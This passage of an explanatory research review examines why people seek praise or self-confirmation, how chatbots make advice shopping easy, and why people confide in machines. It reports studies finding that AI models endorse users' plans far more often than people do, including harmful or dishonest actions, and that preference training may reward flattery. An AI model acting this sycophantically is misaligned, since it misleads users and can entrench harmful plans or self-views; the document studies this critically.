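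Swann, who proposed self-verification, also worked on much of the research on it, including the pooled analysis, and many of the participants were students at one university. Even so, the evidence makes it hard to believe that everyone simply wants praise, or that people with low self-esteem simply want criticism. People with low self-esteem initially like praise, feel better after receiving it, and would rather hear about their strengths.

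### What this predicts for chatbots

These experiments predate modern chatbots, so applying them to chatbots is a matter of inference, and some of the predictions pull in opposite directions.

A chatbot can't end a friendship or ask for a divorce, so if people with negative self-views avoid criticism because they fear rejection, they should be more willing to ask a machine for an unflattering opinion than to ask a new friend. In a 1989 experiment that came close to testing this, Swann, Pelham and Krull told 42 women that a computer was analyzing their personalities. The computer made noises for 17 seconds, printed questions about topics such as their dreams, and made more noises. The women then chose what they wanted to learn from its analysis, using a list of questions that invited either good or bad news.

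Twenty of the women saw themselves as having one clear strength and one weakness. Half of them ranked their strength as the quality they most wanted to hear about, and only 5% ranked their weakness first. They could pick two questions about each quality. For their strength, they picked an average of 1.30 questions inviting good news and 0.70 inviting bad news. For their weakness, they picked 0.75 inviting good news and 1.25 inviting bad news. So they were more interested in hearing about their strength, but they leaned toward bad news when asking about their weakness.

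The researchers worried that people would be less candid with someone they might alienate, so they repeated the study with 48 pairs of college roommates. They found much the same pattern, which suggests that a machine's inability to reject people may matter less than the theory implies. But students who asked for more unfavorable feedback had roommates who liked them less and were less eager to keep living with them, a problem that doesn't arise when people ask a chatbot for criticism.

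A spouse, unlike a chatbot, also has years of evidence about a person. An unflattering remark from a husband or wife may appeal partly because it is well informed. In a first conversation, a chatbot can offer security but has no such evidence, so its verdicts should carry less weight. Memory features that store earlier conversations would narrow that gap, so users may want more verification the longer they use the same system.

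In the laboratory, people with negative self-views accepted praise when they were distracted or had little time to think. Chatbot users are often in a similar position, since they may read a reply in a few seconds on a phone while doing something else. A user who thinks she is a poor writer might enjoy reading that her story is wonderful, then doubt it later. If so, she would rate the reply higher immediately than she would the next day. Ratings may overstate the appeal of praise whenever they are given, because people in Kwang and Swann's studies favored it more when they rated feedback than when they chose it. Preference training relies on such ratings, so it could produce more praise than users with negative self-views would choose.

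A model that repeats a user's self-description satisfies both motives when the description is positive. If a man mentions that he is a patient father and the model replies that his patience is obvious, he gets both praise and confirmation. When the description is negative, praise and agreement require different replies. If a woman types "I ruin every relationship I have", the model could flatter her by denying it or agree with her by accepting it. Either reply can be sycophantic, but a test that looks only for excessive compliments would miss the agreement.

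Agreeing with someone's low opinion of themselves is probably the more dangerous reply, because people who share that opinion can help to keep it in place. Swann describes an experiment in which he and a colleague gave people feedback that contradicted their self-views while their partners sat with them. People whose partners saw them as they saw themselves barely changed their self-views, whether positive or negative. A chatbot that agrees when someone says "I ruin every relationship" might similarly make it harder for friends to change that person's mind.

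Contradicting the user outright may not work either, if she concludes that the chatbot hasn't understood her. Ashokkumar and Swann suggest acknowledging the fault someone sees in themselves while also pointing out something good. A 1992 therapy study that Swann cites offers some evidence for this. Therapists first built a warm relationship with their patients, then gave them feedback, some of it harsh, that confirmed their self-views. Two weeks later, these patients had higher self-esteem and were functioning better than patients who received no feedback. A chatbot could tell the woman that she did go too far, and that people who ruin every relationship don't usually spend a week worrying about how to repair one.

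### What users of AI systems report

Two interview studies touch on these predictions without testing them. In *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026), 28 people, nearly all graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person, in a more constructive light. The sessions took place in the summer of 2024, so the model is old.

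The rewriting made people feel better, but the new text seemed less true to them, much as you would expect from Kwang and Swann's figures for feelings and thoughts. Negative feelings fell by an average of 0.61 points on a five-point scale. Participants' sense that the text reflected who they currently were fell by 1.29 points, and that it was their own by 1.93. But the text came closer to the person they hoped to be, by 0.61 points. One participant found the result so positive that it made "my dark side seem even darker".

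Others felt that the text mirrored their own thoughts, and some of them found this validating. One took it as a sign that their thoughts were "not stupid". Yang and colleagues connect this reaction to self-verification theory, but they did not measure how participants saw themselves beforehand and had no comparison group. Some of the drop in authenticity must also come from participants reading their own stories in someone else's words, since they complained about the style as well as the optimism.

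The users in the other study had much longer relationships with AI. Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions or general chatbots for companionship for four months to five years. Several valued being known by the AI. One called it "a more accurate mirror" than a therapist, partly because they could talk to it for hours. Another said it really understood them, explaining that it was "built on what I taught it".

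That remark fits the idea that users supply the self-view and the system reflects it back. It also raises doubts about how accurate the reflection is, since a therapist can notice things that a client leaves out. A third user had become more confident but couldn't say whether this came from the AI's constant affirmation or from working through problems with it. Eom and Renner recruited everyone through Reddit forums about AI companions, so their sample probably included few people who had tried a companion and found it hollow.

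Neither study can separate wanting praise from wanting confirmation of one's self-view, because neither compared people who have positive self-views with people who have negative ones. Researchers could test this by adapting the methods of the 1990s. They would measure what participants think of themselves, have one chatbot describe them favorably and another describe them as they describe themselves, and vary how long participants have to decide which one to keep talking to. If self-verification works with machines as it does with people, participants with low opinions of themselves should pick the flattering chatbot when rushed and the one that shares their view when they have time to think.

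## How do people choose which friend to ask for advice?

People usually take a problem to someone who is easy to talk to, knows the subject or happens to be around. They look for someone likely to approve mainly when they expect others to condemn them. Some also go advice shopping, choosing advisers or asking one after another to hear the answer they want. Doing this with friends is slow and can cause offense, but a chatbot user can do it in seconds.

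Suppose the woman who quarreled with her sister now plans to stay silent until her sister apologizes. She could ask her mother, who loves both daughters, a colleague who has never met the sister, or a friend who stopped speaking to her own brother years ago. The friend seems most likely to approve, but she is also the only one who knows what such a silence is like. The woman might choose her because she wants approval or because she wants to learn from her experience.

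### Expertise and availability

Sociologists long assumed that people discuss important matters with those closest to them. *Weak ties and the core discussion network* (Small, 2013) tested this with an online survey of about 2,000 Americans. Half of them listed the people they had discussed important matters with in the past six months, then listed the relatives and friends who were important to them. About 45% of the discussion partners, including coworkers, doctors and spiritual leaders, were missing from the second list.

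The other half described their last conversation about something important, and 728 of them explained why they had it with that person. Of these, 45% said the person was good to talk to about any topic, 20% said the person was an expert or insightful on the subject, and 15% said the person was simply available. Another 8% or so said the matter involved the other person, such as a shared cost. Expertise, availability and involvement therefore explain about 43% of the choices, and none of them requires agreement. But Small did not offer "agrees with me" as an answer, and someone who is good to talk to about anything may be someone who rarely objects, so these results can't show how many people were shopping for agreement.

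People's choices loosely fit the reasons they gave. They were 85% more likely than usual to have talked to a coworker when the subject was their career, although coworkers took part in only 8% of all the conversations. Chance also matters, because people sometimes confide in whoever happens to be nearby. Small's *Someone To Talk To* draws on national surveys and interviews with young adults going through major life changes. According to Quartz's *A Harvard sociologist explains why we confide in strangers*, people said they would trust their inner circle, but the last person they had confided in was often a hairdresser or a stranger on a plane.

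People also avoid those closest to them. Small, Brant and Fekete (2024), in *The avoidance of strong ties*, found that Americans with a personal difficulty were as likely to avoid close friends and family as to talk to them. Participants named up to seven people they felt close to, then reported whether they had talked to or avoided each one about specific recent problems (The Society Pages, *The Avoidance of Strong Ties*). Society Today's *When Talking Is Tough* reports avoidance in 37.6% of cases. Whether people avoided someone depended on the combination of person and problem, so someone might hide a career failure from their mother but tell her about a breakup.

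Most of this avoidance was passive, meaning that people never considered telling that person. This doesn't look like shopping for advice, which requires thinking about what each friend would say. But people may still have learned from past reactions whom not to consider.

### When people expect condemnation

The clearest evidence that people choose confidants who are likely to approve comes from stigmatized secrets. For *Secrets and Misperceptions*, Cowan (2014) surveyed 1,640 American adults about miscarriages and abortions. Both are common and easy to conceal, but people judge abortion far more harshly. The table shows what people did after they or their partner had a miscarriage or abortion.

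| | Miscarriage | Abortion |
|---|---|---|
| Told someone | 77% | 66% |
| Average number of people told, if any | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Hid it from someone they usually confide in | 7% | 31% |
| Share of these concealments meant to avoid stigma | 2.5% | 36% |

One woman had not told her father, though they were close, because he "would have judged me". Even for abortion, though, privacy (43%) was a more common reason for secrecy than stigma.

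Cowan also analyzed intake forms from more than 5,000 patients at an abortion clinic. Over 80% of the people the patients had told supported their decision. Excluding male partners, whom women may feel obliged to tell, over 90% did. By comparison, 48% of Americans were pro-choice. This gap probably overstates how selective the women were, because their friends may be more pro-choice than Americans overall, and people who oppose abortion in general may still support a friend. The women were also already at the clinic, so many may have wanted support for a decision they had made rather than advice.

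*To Whom Do We Confide Our Secrets?* (Slepian and Kirby, 2018) found in five studies that compassionate and assertive people heard more secrets, while polite and enthusiastic people heard fewer. Compassion here means empathy and a desire to help, assertiveness means having the drive to act on that desire, and politeness means concern with social rules. The University of Queensland (2018) reported that participants had predicted that politeness would matter to them, but they did not confide in polite people. For secrets in general, then, the people who hear the most are not the ones you would expect someone seeking agreement to choose.

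A polite friend seems most likely to agree, while an assertive one may say something unwelcome. The studies measured who heard secrets but not how those people replied, so they are only indirect evidence against the idea that people choose friends who will agree with them. The evidence fits Nguyen and Slepian's review of research on revealing secrets, which found that the benefits depend on getting support and insight.

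### Agreement without shopping

People can also get agreement without choosing their advisers for it, because friends tend to be alike. Morey, Eveland and Hutchens (2012) note in *The “Who” Matters* that people discuss politics most often with those closest to them, who usually share their views, though they caution that this account may be incomplete. Friends who share political views can also disagree about personal matters, such as whether to forgive a sister.

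Another way is to ask anyone at all and ignore the answers that disagree. Psychologists call this advice discounting, and they often measure it by asking people for a numerical estimate before and after they hear someone else's:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the woman thinks her sister will hold out for two weeks, a friend says ten, and she settles on four, she has given the friend's advice a weight of 0.25. If she thought the two opinions were equally good, she would give it a weight of 0.5. Nautilus' *Can I Give You Some Advice?* (2025) describes a large study, led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, which found that most people tend to disregard even good advice and decide for themselves.

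The woman may discount her friend's advice without being defensive. She knows her own reasons in detail and her friend's only from a short conversation, so it is natural for her to trust her own more. But if she discounts only the friends who object, the effect is much the same as shopping for advice.

### What each request costs

Asking a friend takes up an evening or a lunch break, and the friend may later expect the same in return. It also reveals information that the friend may repeat. In Cowan's survey, 16% of the people who knew about someone else's abortion had told another person, as had 31% of those who knew about someone else's miscarriage.

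*The benefits and burdens of keeping others' secrets* (Slepian and Greenaway, 2018) found that being confided in can be both a boost and a burden for the friend. The burden grows when the secret involves people the friend knows, because the friend then has more to conceal. For example, if a woman tells a secret about her sister to a friend of them both, the friend has to watch what she says to each sister.

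Asking a friend for advice can be riskiest when the person who asked then ignores it. *Seeker beware* (Blunden, Logg and colleagues, 2019) found in nine studies that advisers think worse of people who disregard their advice, and that experts react especially strongly. An early version of the research, also titled *Seeker Beware* (Blunden, Gino and colleagues, 2016), had people recall a time when someone followed or ignored their advice, and measured how willing they were to keep advising that person.

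One of the authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of data fraud in other papers, which Gino denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #33*, a page tracing the sources of the 2019 paper's data, the other four authors report that Gino did not help collect data for any of the studies it lists.

Asking several people can also offend them. *How Asking Multiple People for Advice Can Backfire* describes an experiment in which some advisers learned that they were one of several. Those advisers thought the person asking was more likely to ignore their advice, judged that person less competent, and more often chose to work with someone else.

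People still ask around despite these drawbacks. Of 119 US employees who had sought advice in the past month, 58% had consulted more than one person and 52.9% had ignored recommendations. A second opinion is often sensible, so the 58% were not necessarily all shoppers. A shopper keeps asking until somebody says yes, while someone who wants a second opinion might decide to ask three people and weigh all three answers.

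### How many friends does it take?

If each friend approves a plan with probability *p*, and the friends' answers are independent of one another, then:

average number of conversations until the first yes = 1 ÷ *p*

chance of at least one yes from *n* friends = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a plausible value for *p*. When people answered requests for personal advice and took a clear position, they endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time. At that rate, the woman needs an average of 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6, conversations to find someone who approves of her silence. If she asks three friends, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.61³, or 77%.

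Real friends' answers are not independent. They are reacting to the same plan, and they often have similar values. As a simple model, suppose that with probability *c* all her friends share a single opinion, and that otherwise each makes up their own mind. The correlation between any two friends' answers is then also *c*, and three friends produce at least one yes with probability:

*c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)³]

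With *c* at 0.5, her chance of hearing a yes falls from 77% to 58%. About 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.61), her friends all disapprove, so asking more of them wouldn't help her get a yes. This correlation protects her because friends who all think a plan is bad will raise the same objection.

Cheng and colleagues report that AI models endorsed users' actions "49% more often than humans". The paper's chart shows that this is a gap of 49 percentage points, not a relative increase from 39% to about 58%. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the underlying counts. On the same requests for advice, the 11 models endorsed the action in 77% to 94% of the replies that took a clear position, with an average of about 87%.

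| Chance of at least one yes | Friends, *p* = 0.39 | AI, *p* = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 39% | 87% |
| Three answers, independent | 77% | 99.8% |
| Three answers, correlation 0.5 | 58% | 93% |
| Three answers, always identical | 39% | 87% |

At these rates, a user needs an average of 1.15 answers from an AI to get approval, so most get it from the first answer. The woman would have to ask about four friends to have the same chance of approval as from one question to an AI, even if the friends' opinions were independent.

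The human figure comes from popular Reddit comments and professional columnists, and friends are probably kinder. If friends approve 60% of the time, asking three of them gets at least one yes 94% of the time, and the AI's advantage is mostly that it saves the person two conversations. The rates also exclude replies that took no clear position, which were the majority from both people and models. Counting those as failures to approve lowers the preprint's figures to about 12% for people and 25% for the models. Someone who accepts only explicit approval would then need about eight people or four AI answers.

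### Asking a chatbot again

A chatbot user who dislikes an answer can regenerate it, reword the question or try another chatbot. All three can be advice shopping, and they avoid nearly all the drawbacks of asking friends. The second request takes seconds, nobody expects a favor in return, and the chatbot won't stop giving advice because the user ignored the last answer. A second chatbot normally has no record of the first one's objections. The user still has to disclose the problem to a company, but not to anyone who knows the sister.

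Regenerating an answer helps someone shopping for advice only if the answers vary. The models Yun and colleagues tested contradicted themselves often enough to make a second try worthwhile. But two answers from one model are likely to be more alike than answers from two people, so the table's row for independent answers probably overstates how much regenerating helps.

Rewording can do more because it can change *p* itself. The woman might first ask, "Is it fair to stay silent until my sister apologizes?" If the reply is discouraging, she could try, "I've decided to protect my peace until my sister apologizes. That's healthy, right?" Parikh's tests showed that models agree more readily once the user has announced a choice. A friend who heard both versions would notice the change, but a chatbot wouldn't if she asked again in a new conversation and it had no access to the earlier one.

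Counting regenerated answers would overstate how often users shop for agreement, because people also regenerate replies that are wrong, dull or too long. It would be better to record what the rejected answers contained and whether users stopped as soon as they got one that agreed with them.

Being able to ask an AI again easily matters most for plans that every friend would reject. Cheng and colleagues found that models sided with the writer in 51% of Reddit disputes in which people had ruled against the writer. This is an average over many disputes and models, so the chance of approval on each try may be higher or lower for a particular bad plan. But the result does mean that a user may find approval that no friend would give.

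Shopping also makes approval less informative. Suppose half of all such plans are good, and each friend independently approves 58% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, an average of 39%. If the first friend the woman asks says yes, the chance that her plan is good rises from 50% to 74%. If two friends say no and the third says yes, the chance is 44%, lower than before she asked anyone. A shopper who forgets the first two answers will feel as confident as if she had heard only the third.

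An AI that approves nearly every plan gives a person little information, even the first time she asks. If it endorses 95% of good plans and 79% of bad ones, its approval raises the chance that her plan is good from 50% to only 55%. Its disapproval would be much more informative, lowering the chance to 19%, but someone who keeps asking until she gets approval disregards it.

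## Do people confide in machines because machines judge them less?

People confide in machines partly because they fear judgment, mostly when the subject is embarrassing. On ordinary subjects they tend to prefer a person. Many people who discuss private matters with a chatbot give more practical reasons, such as the price of a therapist.

People might feel less judged by a machine either because its opinion of them has no social consequences or because they expect that opinion to be kind. Suppose the woman who quarreled with her sister had drunk too much at the birthday, a detail she leaves out when she tells her friends. She might tell a chatbot because it won't bring the story up at Christmas or watch how much she drinks at the next party. If that is her only reason, a curt chatbot would do as well as a warm one. But if she wants a kind opinion, a sycophantic chatbot would suit her best.

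### Believing that nobody is listening

Researchers can test whether people confide in machines to avoid being judged by keeping the conversation the same and changing only whether participants believe a person is present. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues did this in *It's Only a Computer* (2014) with 239 adults recruited through Craigslist for a mental health screening interview. The interviewer, an animated woman on a screen, asked questions such as "How easy is it for you to get a good night's sleep?" She nodded, smiled and said she was sorry when she heard bad news.

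The researchers told some participants that a computer ran the interviewer, and told the others that a person in another room controlled her and could see and hear them. They separately varied whether a computer or a person was really in control, so some participants in each group had been told something false.

Afterward, participants rated how much they had feared the interviewer's disapproval. The average score was 16.54 for those who believed in the computer and 18.61 for those who believed in the operator. Who was really in control made no clear difference. The paper gives the effect as *d* = 0.75, but its own test statistic, *F*, implies about half that:

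*d* ≈ 2 × √(*F* ÷ degrees of freedom) = 2 × √(4.90 ÷ 130) ≈ 0.39

*F* compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. The degrees of freedom here are slightly fewer than the number of participants. Those who believed they were talking to a computer also tried less hard to make a good impression, by a similar margin (*d* = 0.37).

The interviewer was equally sympathetic in both groups, so kinder replies can't explain the difference. But privacy may explain some of the effect, because someone who believes nobody is listening has no reason to worry about being overheard, whether or not they fear being judged. One participant complained about the strangers in the other room and added, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

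The analysis covers only 154 people, partly because the researchers left out those who didn't believe what they had been told. It also measured how people felt, not what they revealed. *Advantages of Virtual Agents over Clinical Psychologists during Comprehensive Mental Health Interviews* (Yokotani, Takagi and Wakashima, 2018) reports that a journal article on the research also found that people who believed they were talking to a computer showed sadness on their faces more often.

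### Robots and embarrassing purchases

Holthöwer and van Doorn (2022), in *Robots do not judge*, tested whether people prefer to ask a robot or a person for something embarrassing. They showed some students hemorrhoid cream, a sex toy and a chlamydia test, and sent each student to fetch whichever product embarrassed them most. Other students saw hand cream, a massage ball and a COVID-19 test, and had to fetch the least embarrassing. Students in both groups could ask either a student assistant or a robot, and both used the same words. Among the 98 students analyzed, 75% of those fetching an embarrassing product chose the robot, compared with 32% of the others.

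The pair also ran Facebook ads for an online chat about body fat. Ads about preventing obesity drew clicks on 1.26% of views when they pictured a robot adviser and 0.74% when they pictured a human. For ads about fitness, the rates were 0.93% and 0.73%, a difference that could be due to chance. With 11,815 users spread over four ads, the obesity ads drew only about 37 clicks with the robot and 22 with the human, too few to show that the robot's advantage was larger for the more embarrassing subject.

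In another experiment on why people prefer the robot, 407 people imagined collecting antibiotics from a pharmacy with either a human or a robot behind the counter. They rated from 1 to 7 how judged they felt and how likely they were to get the medicine there.

| Antibiotics for | Felt judged, human | Felt judged, robot | Would collect, human | Would collect, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sexually transmitted disease | 4.10 | 2.77 | 5.15 | 5.48 |
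| An ear infection | 2.10 | 2.21 | 5.94 | 5.24 |

People with the embarrassing prescription felt much less judged by the robot, but they were only slightly more willing to collect the medicine from it. People with the ear infection were less willing to use the robot, and this effect was about twice as large. A general preference for dealing with people works against the appeal of being judged less.

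People also felt more judged by a robot that looked very human than by one that looked like a machine, and they were less willing to get an embarrassing product from it (5.15, against 5.56). Holthöwer and van Doorn cite earlier research that found human-like robots seem warmer, up to a point, so if people had wanted a kind judge, they should have preferred the human-like robot.

Familiarity may have a similar effect. Gratch and colleagues mention a study in which patients who kept talking to an animated agent became more concerned with making a good impression over time, while patients who used a text-based system became less concerned. Most chatbots are text-based, but adding voices and faces could bring back some of the embarrassment.

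### Evaluation without a judge

People can mind an evaluation less when a machine makes it, even if the machine measures the same things a person would. Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, ran five experiments on this with 3,499 people. In one, 117 undergraduates chose between two versions of an app that would track them during a test. Both versions recorded how long the students spent on each question and how they compared with other users, but only one involved a human analyst. Of the students, 79.4% chose the version that used only an algorithm.

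In another experiment, 215 business students considered two similar job offers. Both employers used badges to track how staff interacted, but an algorithm controlled one company's badges and an analyst controlled the other's. The students expected to worry less about being judged by the algorithm (3.95 on a seven-point scale, against 4.70) and said they were more likely to take that job (3.54, against 2.66). Neither job was popular, and in a follow-up study people preferred an employer that didn't track them.

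People seem more bothered by another person's opinion than by a machine ranking them against others, even though the ranking is also an evaluation. However, these participants weren't confiding anything, and someone who accepts tracking by an algorithm may still not want to tell it about a drinking problem.

### When people tell humans more

Other studies find that people open up more to humans. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant named Sam. The participants wrote more to Sam and found Sam more comforting, although most suspected that both were bots.

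This doesn't contradict the robot experiments, because the questions were about neutral subjects such as work, health and personal goals, the sort on which people had preferred a human. The participants also expressed stronger emotions to D12, so word count may not be the best measure of openness. The sample was also very small, with only 22 people.

The evidence on medical chatbots fits less well with the idea that machines feel safer. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation. Everyone read the same conversation, which ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?", and then rated from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to disclose private information. The average was 4.78 for a doctor in the room, 4.23 for a doctor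 on a screen and 3.85 for a chatbot.

More than half of the gap between the doctor in the room and the chatbot appeared when the doctor moved to a screen. The remaining gap, between the doctor on a screen and the chatbot, could be chance. The comparison between those two groups is also poor, because many people in the screen group thought they were dealing with a machine. The screen group rated their agreement with that idea at an average of 5.12 out of 7, not far below the chatbot group's 5.92.

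People also felt no less inhibited with the chatbot than with a doctor. Alsaad and colleagues suggest that trust matters more than embarrassment when the stakes are high. That is plausible for a question about hallucinations, since the answer could affect a person's treatment. But people who only imagine a doctor may underestimate how awkward it would be to answer one.

Yokotani and colleagues had both a virtual agent and an experienced clinical psychologist interview 55 Japanese students. The students felt far more understood by the psychologist and told him more about depression and social anxiety. But four students with signs of an eating disorder told the agent things that they hid from the psychologist or played down. One woman told only the agent that her periods had stopped, and a man reported a lower body weight to the agent than to the psychologist.

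The psychologist generally heard more, perhaps because he asked more detailed questions. He was also a man, while the agent appeared as a woman, so the four students may have been avoiding a man's opinion of their bodies rather than any human's.

### Kind words from a machine

People seem to want more than a kind judge, because a sympathetic machine satisfies them less once they know it is a machine. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* describes nine experiments on this AI label effect, in which more than 6,000 participants rated the same replies as more supportive when they believed a human had written them.

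How much the label matters depends on what the reply offers. According to Harvard's D3 research institute, the label made almost no difference when a reply showed that the writer understood the problem, but it mattered when the reply shared the person's feelings or expressed care. BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that some participants were even willing to wait days or weeks for a human to answer.

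Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate relationship advice in two experiments, with 641 and 500 participants. The AI's advice scored higher for overall quality, understanding and apparent willingness to help.

People may choose a human but like the machine's reply better. *The AI Empathy Choice Paradox* reports four studies in which 691 people could choose to receive empathy from a human or an AI. They picked a human 57% to 62% of the time, according to *The AI Empathy Paradox* on Michael Inzlicht's website, yet they rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathetic and more validating. Surveys that ask people which they would prefer without showing them any replies can miss this.

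Li and Shih, in *Managing Anger*, tested whether validation can make up for the AI label. They asked 1,208 employed Americans to write about something at work that had made them angry and then discuss it with a partner over five rounds of messages. The partner was always OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some participants knew it was an AI, and others believed it was an expert named Emily Carter, who had a fake LinkedIn profile.

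In every group, the chatbot suggested a less upsetting way to see the incident, for example that a rude colleague might have problems at home. In half the groups, it also validated the person's feelings by naming the emotion, calling it legitimate and claiming to share it. Validating the anger did not mean agreeing that the colleague was to blame.

| Partner | Replies | Help with anger (1–7) | Fall in anger (points) | Wish to continue (1–7) |
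|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Neutral | 3.45 | 0.92 | 2.89 |
| AI | Validating | 3.82 | 1.18 | 3.14 |
| "Human" | Neutral | 4.03 | 1.24 | 3.22 |
| "Human" | Validating | 4.30 | 1.49 | 3.43 |

Validation brought the AI close to a neutral human, but a validating human still did better. People's desire to keep talking to the AI rose from 2.89 to 3.14 with validation, but that rise could be chance.

The comparison may unduly favor the human label, because Li and Shih excluded 87 people who didn't believe that Emily Carter was human and had no reason to make a similar cut in the AI groups. Those who remained may have been more trusting or had better conversations. Even so, there is no sign that knowing the partner was a machine helped, perhaps because each person was describing somebody else's bad behavior and so had little to be ashamed of.

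### Cost, privacy and having nobody else

A chatbot is also cheap, is available at any hour and has no connection to the user's family. People might confide in it for these reasons even if they don't fear anyone's judgment.

*I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 adults, 60 of them LGBTQ+, in August and September 2026 about 15 situations involving mental health, sexual health and relationships. LGBTQ+ participants were about 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot in a given situation. You might expect the opposite if fear of judgment were the main motive, because LGBTQ+ people often have good reason to expect judgment. The comparison group had only 13 people, so the true gap could be close to zero.

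When people explained their reasons in their own words, they often gave more than one. The paper cites nine participants who mentioned cost, six who wanted to avoid being criticized or mocked, and three who had nobody else to ask, though these may not be complete counts. Three of the six who mentioned criticism also mentioned cost or having nobody else, so it is hard to name a single motive for them.

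One way to separate fear of judgment from practical obstacles is to consider whether people would still choose a chatbot if therapy were free. One participant used AI because it was "free, full stop, I'd rather an actual therapist in all cases", and would presumably switch. Another, a lesbian in a rural, religious area, said she would be more comfortable asking an "unbiased, non-judging chatbot" than someone who might be prejudiced. She might still prefer the chatbot to a free therapist from the same town.

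A desire for privacy can lead people to confide in a chatbot or to withhold information from it. One participant who had not yet come out asked a chatbot how their sexual orientation might change after transitioning. Another used AI partly because it felt private, but would not mention his gender or orientation to it because he feared that the government might be tracking transgender people. Using a chatbot let the first participant avoid exposure to people they knew, but the second worried about who might get hold of the records.

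Participants also disagreed about whether they wanted kindness. Some liked having a chatbot "validate" their emotions, and Hobbs and colleagues note that these people often lacked support elsewhere. Others complained that AI was "pandering" or "too pro-me". Many valued AI for seeming neutral, which is closer to wanting no judgment than to wanting approval.

Accounts like these show how people understand their own choices, but not how much each reason matters. Someone may sincerely say that a chatbot doesn't judge them, yet have turned to it because they couldn't get an appointment soon enough. Alsaad and colleagues note that many of the earlier findings about openness with chatbots came from qualitative studies, which rely on such accounts. They found no drop in inhibition in their own experiment.

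### Which subjects, and which people?

The preference for machines is clearest when people have to report something that others might condemn. Gratch and colleagues cite a pooled analysis from 1996, which found that people disclosed more on computer forms than in traditional assessments, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatized behavior. Yokotani and colleagues mention studies in which people reported more binge drug use, prostitution and unprotected sex to a text-based system than to an interviewer. In a 2016 study that Raveendhran and Fast describe, people preferred a human interviewer for less sensitive subjects but a virtual interviewer for more sensitive ones.

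People don't prefer a machine just because a topic is intimate. In the survey by Hobbs and colleagues, only 12% of the LGBTQ+ participants had asked or would ask AI for tips on a new sexual experience, compared with an average of 39% for the other relationship questions. People may find it easier to admit an embarrassing fact to a machine than to ask it about an experience it can't have.

There is less evidence about who feels this most. People who worry a lot about what others think should benefit more, and *Virtual humans elicit socially anxious interactants' verbal self-disclosure* (2010) connects social anxiety with talking to virtual humans. People with psychiatric symptoms are also likely to benefit. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) describe stigma as an obstacle to admitting such symptoms and propose virtual interviewers that build rapport to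 overcome it. People who have understanding friends and can afford a therapist have less reason to turn to a machine.

By this reasoning, the woman is more likely to tell a chatbot about the drinking than about how much she misses her sister, which she might want to tell a friend.

### Why does approval feel good when it costs nothing?

A friend who tells a woman "You were right to say it" after a quarrel with her sister takes a risk. The friend may have to defend that view to the sister, and the woman may blame her if the quarrel gets worse. A chatbot runs no such risk, which is why it is safe to confess to, but its approval should therefore be worth very little, especially if it approves of nearly everyone.

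One explanation is that people respond to social cues automatically. Most of the 22 adults who wrote more to Sam suspected it was a bot, yet they still treated it somewhat like a human listener. On this view, kind words feel good before people think about who produced them. This fits the earlier finding that people enjoy praise immediately but need time to decide whether it is true.

People may also confide in machines because they want acknowledgment, and its effect may not depend much on who gives it. In the anger study, validation reduced anger by a further 0.26 points when people knew their partner was an AI and by 0.25 when they thought it was human. The groups were small, so the real effects could differ by about 0.3 points in either direction. Li and Shih found that the AI's validation worked largely by making it seem more empathetic and supportive. But they measured those impressions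 after the conversation, so people may have rated the AI as more empathetic because they already felt better.

People may also trust a chatbot's approval because, unlike a friend who might say "You were right" to keep the peace, it seems to have no reason to flatter them. Several participants in the survey by Hobbs and colleagues described AI as neutral, logical or objective. Someone who believes this could take a chatbot's agreement as impartial, which would be a mistake if preference training had taught it to agree.

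A less generous answer is that AI empathy works like a placebo. According to the newsletter Mindful AI, a writer named Thornton argues that the relief is real but depends on deception, because sympathetic words normally signal a feeling and the machine has none. The anger study supports only part of this. People who knew they were talking to an AI still felt better when it validated them, so the relief didn't depend on mistaking it for a person. But the chatbot also told them it shared their feelings, and the study can't show whether validation would have worked as well without that claim.

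## Given a choice, do users pick the AI that agrees with them?

A small majority do. In the most direct test so far, 54.6% of people who tried three chatbots wanted to continue with the one that agreed with them, compared with about 33% expected by chance. In other experiments, people rated an agreeing chatbot higher than a disagreeing one and were more willing to use it again. But these preferences are modest, and people seem to mind disagreement more than they enjoy extra flattery.

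### How often do models take the user's side?

Cheng and colleagues calculated their endorsement rates, about 87% for AI models and 39% for people, from replies to 3,027 requests for personal advice. They also tested the 11 models on 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each reply as endorsing the action, rejecting it, endorsing it only by implication, or taking no position. The rates exclude the last two categories because even people struggle to tell them apart. Two trained annotators agreed on 84% of replies when separating only endorsement from rejection, but on 49% when using all four categories.

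Some press reports understated the gap between how often models and people affirm users, because they treated percentage points as percent. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* said a model is "49 percent more likely" than a human to affirm the user's view, but the models affirmed users about 2.2 times as often as people did.

When the researchers also counted unclear replies, two of the 11 models, Mistral-7B and Qwen, explicitly endorsed users no more often than people did. On the harmful statements, the models' endorsement rate averaged 47%, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek. GPT-5's 57% is based on only the 8% of replies in which it took a side.

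### Approval compared with disapproval

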